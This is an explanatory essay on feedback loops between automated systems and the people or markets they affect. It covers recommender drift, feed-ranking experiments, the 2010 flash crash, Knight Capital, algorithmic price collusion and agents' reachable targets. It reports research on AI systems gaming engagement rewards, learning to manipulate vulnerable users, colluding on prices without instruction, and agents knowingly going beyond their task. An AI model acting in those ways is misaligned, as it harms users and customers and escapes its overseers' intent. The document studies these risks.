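The theorem also assumes that a given model leads to the same data every time it is deployed. But people remember what they have seen, so they may respond differently to a model that a company withdraws and later brings back. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but they chose the rule for how applicants respond to the model, so their simulation illustrates the theorem without measuring any real population's sensitivity.

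### Gaining accuracy by changing people

Retraining changes viewing as a side effect. A system can also score better because people have changed, as in this example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose 70% of sports fans and 30% of other users click on a sports post when the system predicts a 50% chance of a click for everybody. For every 10 points the system moves a group's prediction away from 50%, the group's real click rate moves 2 points in the same direction.

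Ordinary retraining settles on predictions of 75% for fans and 25% for the others, which match the real rates exactly. The average squared error is 0.1875, all of it due to not knowing which individuals will click. If the model instead predicts 83% and 17%, the real rates become about 77% and 23%, so the predictions are wrong. But the average squared error falls to 0.1833 because the people in each group now behave more alike. A company that tried many models and kept the one with the lowest error would choose the exaggerated predictions, and the gap between the two groups' click rates would widen.

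In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined when a learning system will exploit its ability to change the distribution of its own inputs. They call such a change *auto-induced distributional shift*. A news site's recommender can cause it by changing who reads the site, for example if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, or by changing what the remaining readers want. Such shifts can also be useful. A collision warning is meant to change the data on collisions by making drivers brake in time.

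Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its error on current data, without accounting for how its predictions will affect later data. Krueger and colleagues added an outer process that selects models by their results over a longer period. In *population-based training*, several models train in parallel, and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth.

They first compared the two methods on a very small task. A model had to predict two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best guess for each was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at later steps, and so easier to predict. Both methods used the same scoring rule. Models with ordinary training learned to guess zero, but many with population-based training learned to guess above 0.5, which reduced their accuracy immediately but increased it by more later.

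Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news recommender, in which population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. For the same accuracy, it also produced larger changes in who used the service. They also tried a remedy, moving the models between separate copies of the environment so that no model stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not in the simulated recommender. These results could also matter for companies that do not use population-based training, because people who run several rankings for months and keep the one with the best figures are also selecting on long-run results.

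Later simulations reached similar results with reinforcement learning, where a reward can come long after the choice that earned it. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh found that a simple recommender learned to polarise simulated users early on, because polarised users responded more consistently to its recommendations. Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed using past records to estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. In their simulations, a recommender penalised for large preference changes avoided manipulating users and still held their interest.

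These results all depend on assumptions about how users change. Krueger and colleagues state that they built the shift into their news simulation, and that their finding is how much a change of training method increases it. The simulations show that a learning system can raise its score by changing its users if such changes are possible, but not that real people become more predictable in this way or that any platform's recommender has scored better as a result. Testing that would require a platform's records of successive models and a group of users whom those models had not influenced.

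### Experiments on live feeds

Outside researchers can test one part of the loop without a platform's help by changing a feed and measuring the effect on the people who read it. Many of these experiments measure *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 American users of X in summer 2024. *Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least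 four of these attitudes counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down the feed for some participants and adding extra ones for others. Each group had a comparison group with an unaltered feed.

Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 points colder. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates nearly reach zero. Anger and sadness also moved in the expected direction while people were reading, but the survey after the experiment detected no difference in emotions. That survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change in warmth lasted.

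The experiment had no detectable effect on how much people posted, shared or used X. Hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts overall attracted more than non-political ones. This is evidence against the idea that ranking by engagement favours hostility in particular. But Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which toxic content did increase engagement, so the question remains open.

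*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examined X's own ranking. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change. When people who had been using the algorithm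 switched it off, none of the political attitudes changed detectably.

The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of its posts from conservative accounts would have been 60% higher than for people who had never switched. A ranking algorithm can therefore affect what people see even after they stop using it. The same chronological rule produced different feeds depending on what users had seen before, contrary to the assumption behind the retraining theorem.

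People who choose the chronological feed may also respond differently from those who keep the default. Only 24% of participants used the chronological feed at the start, and they were older and better educated. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits could still contribute to it. The effect's conservative direction was found on X in 2023 and may not hold for other platforms or years.

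Their result changes how to read a well-known null finding. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and found no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Removing reshared posts or showing less from like-minded sources also had no effect in related experiments. These users had already spent years with the algorithm, so it may have helped form their views even though changing it did not quickly alter them.

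The largest of the recent experiments ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues used one of five rankings to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, and left a control group's feeds alone. Two of the rankings moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Of the other three, one added posts that contradict stereotypes of the two parties, another replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both sides, and the third added news from reliable outlets.

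Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The effect on the combined polarisation index was very small, at 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points to about two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States, but that comparison reflects how slowly polarisation rises as much as how strong the treatment was.

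The researchers found no effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other side and support for partisan violence. Knowledge of the news did not improve, even among people whose feeds contained added news. Users rated their experience slightly worse. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but time on X rose by 19, which suggests that X's own ranking did not maximize the time people spent there.

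The polarisation result would be weak evidence on its own, because it passed a 1-in-20 threshold but not a stricter one. With ten main outcomes each tested at 1 in 20, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% if the outcomes are independent and no treatment works. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes it more believable. The effect might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking, since the extension did not work on phones and the people who write posts had no reason to change. Stray and colleagues expect creators to become more constructive if a ranking rewards it. Some creators might instead learn to imitate whatever the ranking software treats as constructive.

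Removing hostile posts can also affect readers in ways that a measure of polarisation would miss. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks while a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from some of them. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations in this group, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of random posts from another group had no such effect, so disruption of the feed probably did not cause the rise.

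Loneliness rose too, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that users can learn what people around them care about even from a hostile post. Their sample is small, and the larger experiment by Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being. But only one of the larger experiment's five rankings targeted toxic posts, and it moved them down the feed without hiding them. The two experiments are a reason to measure readers' mental health before a platform hides toxic posts widely.

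None of these field experiments measured how the changes in users affected the platform's next model. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to testing the whole loop, because it concerns rankings that respond to what people choose. In its controlled experiment, personalising the ranking and rewarding engagement together increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

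### Language models that write for an audience

A recommender chooses among posts that other people have written, while a language model can rewrite the post itself. It can do this without retraining if its next prompt includes its earlier posts. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. They asked agents to make posts more engaging over several rounds, each starting from the agent's previous work. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity, although the researchers had not asked for toxic posts.

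The experiment had no live audience, so it does not show how real readers would have reacted. But it exposes a weakness in testing posts one at a time before release. The model is the same in every round and its first post may be harmless, so this testing would miss a problem that appears only after several revisions.

Training on an audience's reactions can have similar, lasting effects. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the headline result for social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with a 188.6% increase in disinformation. An increase that large may reflect a low starting level, and the simulated users were themselves language models. However, the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, at least for shopping, where product descriptions by models trained on simulated customers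 made real people more likely to buy. That test doesn't show whether real readers would reward the disinformation.

A model can have a good average rating while harming some of its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. The flattering version of GPT-4o shows that feedback from real users can also make a model's behavior worse, though OpenAI's account does not suggest that the model targeted particular users.

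Language models also affect their successors through the web, because people publish generated text and developers collect it to train later models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) summarises research showing that repeated training on generated text can make a model lose some of the original range of language or degrade in other ways, an effect known as *model collapse*. Fresh or accumulated human data can keep repeated training stable.

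The arithmetic resembles that of the sports videos. Suppose people write sentences of 20 words on average, and a model has drifted to 30. If a fifth of each new training set is human writing and the rest comes from the latest model, the average falls to 28 words after one round of training and 26.4 after two, and keeps moving towards 20. Without human writing, nothing pulls it back. An average is easier to restore than rare words or unusual opinions, which may not appear at all in a small sample of human text. The human writing also has to stay independent of the models, and it will become less independent if people who read generated text every day start to write like it.

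## When the output is an order or a price

A trading program can take less than a second to change the price it reads, while a recommender may take weeks to change its audience. The program's order leads to a trade that moves the price, and the program uses the new price to decide its next order. Every other program watching the market reads the new price too. A shop's pricing software is part of a similar but slower loop, in which customers go elsewhere and rivals change their own prices.

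### How a trade moves the price

An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of the offers to buy and sell waiting at each price. Suppose buyers are offering $100 a share for 500 shares, $99.90 for another 500 and $99.80 for 500 more. Someone who sells 1,500 shares at once uses up all three offers, and the next seller gets less than $99.80. Some buyers may also lower their offers because they suspect the seller knows something bad about the company. *Price impact* is the change in price that a trade causes for either reason.

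In the simplest model, price impact is linear:

Δp = λ × Q

Here Δp is the change in price and Q is the quantity traded, counted as negative for a sale. The constant λ measures how thin the market is. If λ is 1 cent per 1,000 shares, a sale of 20,000 shares lowers the price by 20 cents. In real markets λ changes from hour to hour and rises sharply when buyers withdraw. Some analysts prefer a square-root model, in which an order four times as large moves the price only twice as much.

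Price impact can create a feedback loop when traders sell because prices have fallen. Suppose a 1% fall makes a group of funds sell enough to lower the price by another 0.5%. That leads to more selling and a further fall of 0.25%, and so on until the total fall reaches 2%. If each fall is g times the previous one, the total is the first fall multiplied by 1/(1 − g). With g = 0.9, a 1% fall becomes 10%. At g = 1 or more, the price keeps falling until buyers step in or the funds run out of assets to sell.

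Real funds have come close to that limit. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) cites research on leveraged exchange-traded funds, which use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the market's daily gains and losses. These funds have to sell after a fall. In 2008 and 2009, a 1% fall in financial stocks would have made them sell about $1 billion. Those sales would have lowered prices by about another 1%, according to the paper's formula for price impact.

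### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-studied loop of this kind involved trading volume as well as price. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling amid rumours that Greece would default on its debts. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the contracts for sale were worth about $4.1 billion.

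The fullest official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The seller had left the order to a program that sold at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take. Volume is often a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb, since heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy. The program completed the order in about 20 minutes, whereas traders had taken five or six hours to complete two orders of similar size in the months before.

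High-frequency traders, whose programs trade many times a second and keep only a small stock of contracts, were among the first to buy. Other buyers bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which passed the selling pressure on to share prices. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used exchange records of every account's trades to measure how many contracts the intermediaries could take on. Over four days, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Buyers who meant to keep the contracts were too few to absorb the rest of a 75,000-contract order.

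Once the high-frequency traders held as much as they were willing to, they began to sell, mostly to one another. The regulators' staff called this a "hot potato" effect. In 14 seconds just before the market paused, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. A contract that passes through ten firms adds ten to the volume without bringing in a new investor who wants to own it. The selling program used volume as a measure of how much the market could take, so it sold faster.

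By 2:45:28, traders were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of what they had offered at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, stopped trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, would move the price too far. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. The E-mini had lost about 5% in five minutes, and it regained the loss over the next ten.

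The disorder in individual shares lasted longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 300 securities traded at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 a share to one cent and recovered within four minutes, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Many of the worst trades came from stop orders that ordinary investors had placed to protect themselves. An order in another market had affected these investors, and the fund group's program received no data on what was happening to them.

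### How a 9% rule can feed itself

A toy model shows when a rule based on volume gets out of control. Let V be the volume in one minute and B the volume that would occur without the program. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells leads to m more trades as other firms pass contracts around. Then

V this minute = B + 0.09 × (1 + m) × V last minute

If 0.09 × (1 + m) is less than 1, volume settles at a steady level. If it is more than 1, each minute's sales produce enough volume to justify larger sales in the next. The threshold is m = 10.1, or about ten extra trades for each contract sold. The table assumes a background volume of 10,000 contracts a minute.

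| Minute | Contracts sold if m = 4 | Contracts sold if m = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 1,953 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 3,185 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 4,626 |
| 5 | 1,606 | 6,313 |

With m = 4, sales level off at about 1,640 contracts a minute. With m = 12, they are seven times their starting level by the fifth minute and still growing. The program follows its rule exactly in both cases. A limit on the price or on the number of contracts sold per minute would have broken the loop.

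The official figures suggest that the loop was weaker than the rule allowed. According to the regulators' staff, high-frequency traders accounted for nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, or about a third of the volume. Total volume must then have been about 420,000 contracts, which would put the program's 9% target at about 38,000 for those three minutes. But the program sold only about 35,000 in the whole 13 minutes to 2:45. It must have fallen behind its target during the steepest part of the fall, so its response to volume can explain only part of what happened.

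### How much did the order cause?

Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash the order caused. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated the price impact of large sales from about 400,000 orders in American shares, then applied the result to five crashes. They compared their estimates with the conventional view that selling 1% of a market lowers its price by about 1%.

| Event | Actual fall | Fall predicted from the sales | Conventional prediction |
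|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 1929 | 25% | 46.4% | 1.4% |
| Crash of 1987 | 32% | 16.8% | 0.6% |
| George Soros's sales, 1987 | 22% | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Société Générale's sales, 2008 | 9.4% | 10.8% | 0.4% |
| Flash crash, 2010 | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

The formula does much better than the conventional view, but its prediction for the flash crash is only about an eighth of the actual fall. The prediction ranges from 0.4% to 2.9%, depending on assumptions about volatility and which markets to count together. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the speed of the sale explains the difference. The program sold about 15 times faster than traders had sold similar orders, and in one of their models the temporary part of the price impact grows in proportion to speed. If the whole impact grew that way, the predicted fall would be about 9%, more than the actual fall. They chose the five events because each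 followed a large sale whose size later became public, so the comparison does not show how often such sales pass without a crash.

The program sold about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the pause, while prices were rising, which makes it harder to blame the size of the order alone. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that traders take very fast selling as a sign that bad news is coming, and buy again when no news arrives. On this view, the order affected prices mostly through what other traders inferred from it.

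Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders behaved differently during the crash. The relation between these traders' holdings and the price was statistically the same as on the three days before. But they sold about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, when hardly anyone was buying and prices were falling steeply. An earlier version of the paper, from 2011, concluded that they had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. They could have behaved as usual and still made it worse, because a strategy that does little harm on an ordinary day can do a great deal of harm when there are few buyers.

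In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen look outside the E-mini market and find suggestive evidence that traders stopped buying in one market and selling in another, which left the fund group dependent on buyers in Chicago. American prosecutors blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. In a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the whole order book at intervals of a thousandth of a second and found it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, where imbalances had almost no effect on later prices. They think the fund group's order and an already unsettled market are enough to explain the data.

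Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a late label, and the recovery started at about the same time. Traders may have returned because of the pause, or because they could again tell which prices were current. Nobody can rerun the afternoon to find out, and outside researchers do not have the programs that were trading. The order very probably set off the fall, but how far prices fell seems to have depended on how few buyers remained and how quickly others could return.

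### Knight Capital and the eighth server

The flash crash began with a program that followed its users' instructions. Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its instructions reached software that its staff had forgotten. The main account is the SEC order that settled the case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used an automated router to break up customers' large orders and send the pieces to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left it on its servers. While Power Peg was in use, another piece of code counted the shares bought or sold and stopped the router once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter earlier in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked with it. Power Peg no longer did, but this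 had no effect while it was switched off.

In July 2012 Knight's engineers wrote new code so the router could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. To mark these orders, they reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had previously switched on Power Peg. The new code was meant to replace the old on all eight servers, but according to Feldman's summary of the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them, and no second technician checked.

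When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag went to all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete. In 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router sent more than 4 million orders and traded 397 million shares. Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It survived only because investors put in $400 million a few days later.

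The old code on the eighth server was an overlooked target. The engineers knew what the flag meant in the new program, but they did not plan for what it would do on a machine that still ran the old one. A list of everything that read the flag would have revealed the problem, whereas more thorough testing of the new code would not have, because the new code worked.

Knight also had feedback that it did not use. From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When trading went wrong, the engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers too, so the attempted fix increased the flow of orders. In STPA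 terms, the engineers' process model was wrong, and Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, which left no time to correct the model by trial and error.

Knight's orders also affected other investors. In 75 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of all trading and helped move the price by more than 5%. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards to stop erroneous orders before they reached the market. A limit on the total value of shares the router could buy would have stopped it within minutes, even without detecting the old code.

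### Prices that rise without an agreement

Unlike Knight's software, which harmed its owner, pricing software can harm customers while doing what its owner wants, which is to earn more. Competition law in the United States and Europe forbids firms to agree on prices, but a firm may generally set a high price on its own. If two programs learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, customers pay as much as they would to a cartel, and a court may find no agreement to punish. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion and defines it by the absence of any human design to collude.

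Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Two simulated firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. If each firm sets the best price for itself given the other's price, both charge about $1.47 and earn 22.3 cents per potential customer. If they acted as one monopoly, both would charge about $1.92 and earn 33.7 cents. Calvano and colleagues measured where the firms' profits fell between these two levels:

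profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means a perfect cartel.

Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Its program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation. A situation was the pair of prices the two firms had charged in the previous round, so 15 possible prices gave 225 situations. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried one at random, and then adjusted the estimate for the chosen price according to the profit it earned. Random choices became rarer as the experiment went on.

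The programs typically ended with a profit gain of 70–90%. At 85%, each firm in the example earns 32 cents, about 44% more than under competition. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and was still 56% with four.

High prices alone could have meant that the programs had learned badly. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round after both had settled on high prices. The other program cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both gradually returned to the high level. The retaliation usually made the cut unprofitable. Nobody had programmed this threat of retaliation, which also holds human cartels together.

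Critics have disputed both the interpretation and the relevance. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Abada and Lambin (2023) found that such prices can arise because the programs stop exploring too early and so never learn that undercutting is profitable. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A shop that changed its prices once a day would take about a thousand years to complete 365,000 rounds. It could train the program in a simulation first, but its real rival might not behave like the simulated one. The simulated market also had constant costs, steady demand and no new competitors, so the programs only had to adapt to each other.

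The objection about speed does not apply to language models, because they have learned something about pricing before the first round. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4 in a market much like Calvano's. In each round, a model read the recent prices and profits and the notes it had written for itself, then set a new price. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds, although the instructions contained nothing about cooperating with the other firm.

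Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the model was told not to do anything that would undermine profitability, it set higher prices than when it was reminded that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases. A shop owner could easily write either instruction with no thought of collusion. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars was one reason the models kept prices up, and obtained similar results in auctions.

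Models can also avoid competing by specialising. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) placed agents in a market where firms choose how much of each of several products to make, and the total supply sets the price. The agents divided the products among themselves, which leaves customers with fewer sellers of each. An authority that compared only the prices of identical goods might miss this.

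These experiments are closer to practice than a table of 225 situations, but their markets are still invented. Two copies of the same model may anticipate each other more easily than two firms with different software would, and real customers can delay a purchase or buy something else. But the use of such agents is no longer hypothetical. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites both a published blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents with Claude and work on language models that set prices for online shops.

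Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations, after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station altered its prices. Profit margins rose at stations that seemed to have adopted it, but only if they had competitors nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. This pattern is consistent with the software weakening competition, since a program that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations with no competitors. But the findings depend on inferred adoption, and the study cannot show how the programs worked.

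Trading programs may be able to do something similar. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated investors who know something about an asset's value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Heavy trading moves the price and reveals what the investors know, so they earn more as a group if each trades less aggressively. The simulated investors learned to do this and earned more than they would have under competition, without agreeing or communicating.

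Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. When there was little random trading, an unexpected price movement revealed that somebody had traded heavily, and the other programs responded by trading heavily for a while. This works like the retaliation in Calvano's experiment. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could not detect each other's heavy trades this way, but they shared a flaw in how they learned. Heavy trades sometimes lost money through bad luck, and a program that made such a loss rarely tried the trade again, so it never learned that the trade was usually profitable. All the programs became too cautious, and all of them gained as a result. In both cases market prices contained less information about the asset's value, which harms everyone who relies on those prices.

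The criticisms of Calvano's work apply here too, since the programs are simple and the market is simulated. Professional investors also have a strong incentive to notice when they could profit from a rival's caution. But a shared flaw in learning requires no strategic skill, so it could arise in crude programs as well as sophisticated ones.

### When many firms use similar models

Shared flaws matter even if nobody gains from them, because similar programs tend to trade in the same direction at the same time. Suppose 100 firms each buy or sell 1,000 E-minis. If they decide independently, most of the trades cancel out, and the typical imbalance is about 10,000 contracts (1,000 times the square root of 100). If they all sell because they use the same model, the imbalance is 100,000, even though no firm has become larger or more reckless. At the rate that Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate for the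 E-mini market in 2010, the first imbalance would move the price by about 0.08% and the second by about 0.8%, before any effect of speed or panic.

This has happened in markets before, with much simpler rules. In 1987 many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling stock index futures as prices fell in order to limit losses. Kyle and Obizhaeva report that traders had discussed the danger before that year's crash, but that economists generally dismissed it because the sales were such a small share of the market. Portfolio insurers sold about $13 billion during the crash, and prices fell by 32%. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that these sales can explain about half of the fall.

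In a second episode, in August 2007, funds that picked shares using statistical models lost heavily over a few days while the overall market moved little. Khandani and Lo (2007) argued in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one or more large funds had sold quickly, causing losses at funds with similar holdings and forcing them to sell too. They had to infer this from a simulated strategy because funds keep their positions secret.

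Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that dividing a market can make it more stable. In 1929 much speculative money sat in separate pools, each devoted to a single company's shares. By their formula, the same total sale would move prices a fifth as much in a market split into 125 equal, isolated parts as in one unified market. With this looser coupling, however, investors need more capital to keep trading orderly on normal days.

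The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern about AI in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). It warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, making a shock worse. Firms might rely on the same few models or the same data, so a flaw in one of them could affect many firms at once. The committee also warned that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, or that models might collude without their managers' knowledge.

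The evidence behind these warnings was mostly about how widely firms use AI, rather than how AI behaves in a market. A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024 found that 75% of British financial firms already used some form of AI. The three most common suppliers provided 44% of the outside models that firms named. But firms described only 2% of their uses as fully autonomous, and many uses were in areas such as fraud detection and internal efficiency, where a shared error would not directly move a market price.

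In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, named correlated trading and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring either risk. They lacked common definitions and comparable data, and found it hard to judge how critical a given AI service was to the firms that used it. An authority in that position cannot tell whether the firms that buy a certain model would all sell on the same day, even though it can count those firms.

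However, in a US Federal Reserve working paper called *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that language models herded less than people had in a classic laboratory test. Each participant in the test receives private information about an asset, sees what earlier participants did, and decides whether to buy or sell. The models relied more on their private information than people had, but they could be made to herd when they were instructed to maximise profit and following the crowd was the best way to do so. Each model also received separate information, which would not happen if many firms fed the same data to the same model.

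In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and called for stress tests designed around it. Such a test could give firms' models the same simulated fall in prices and add up the orders they send. The total would directly measure how alike the models are, which no survey of suppliers can do.

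## When an agent chooses its own targets

A trading program can send orders only to the exchanges its owner has connected it to, and a valve controller can move only the valve it is wired to. Their owners may not foresee the later effects, but they can name the first thing each output affects. An agent's owner often can't, because once someone gives the agent a task, it works out step by step which files to open, which commands to run and which computers to contact. Its first target may be something nobody had in mind when the task began.

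### What an agent can reach

An agent's *reachable targets* are everything it could affect with its tools, accounts and network access, whether or not anyone intended it to. Most have nothing to do with its task. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to tidy a folder of old test files, and runs it under the developer's account because that is quicker than creating a new one. The agent can also reach the customer database, because the developer repaired a fault in it last year and left the database password in a settings file.

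| What the agent has | What it can affect |
|---|---|
| The task | The files in the test folder |
| The developer's account | Every other folder the developer can change, the shop's code and the developer's email |
| The password in the settings file | The live customer database |
| Control of the database | Customers, because a nightly program emails everyone whose order has changed |

One of the old test files is a script that empties a database and refills it with sample data. It acts on whichever database the settings file names, and since a repair last year that has been the live database. If the agent runs the script to see whether it still works, the shop loses its orders. The agent has access to the database because it inherited that access with the account, not because anyone decided it should.

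The shop could have discovered much of this in advance, since most systems can list what an account is allowed to open. Such a list would usefully supplement an STPA drawing, which shows the commands that designers know about, but it would still be incomplete. If the agent finds a password along the way, it can also reach everything that password opens, and an unknown security flaw exposes targets that no list of permissions contains. An agent's reachable targets can therefore multiply in the middle of a task, unlike a valve's connections, which stay the same until somebody rewires the plant.

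### Three different errors

Access does no damage until the agent uses it. The agent may act on the wrong object, as when the script empties the live database instead of a test one. It may mistake a real system for a simulated one, which is mostly a danger in testing. Or it may knowingly go beyond its task. "Knowingly" here means only that, before acting, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the system was real or off limits. Models of this kind usually write out their reasoning as they work. The text may omit some of what determines the next step, but it is the best evidence investigators have.

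The harm to the database's owner may be the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Separate passwords and clear labels prevent mix-ups but do much less to stop an agent that has read the label and proceeds anyway.

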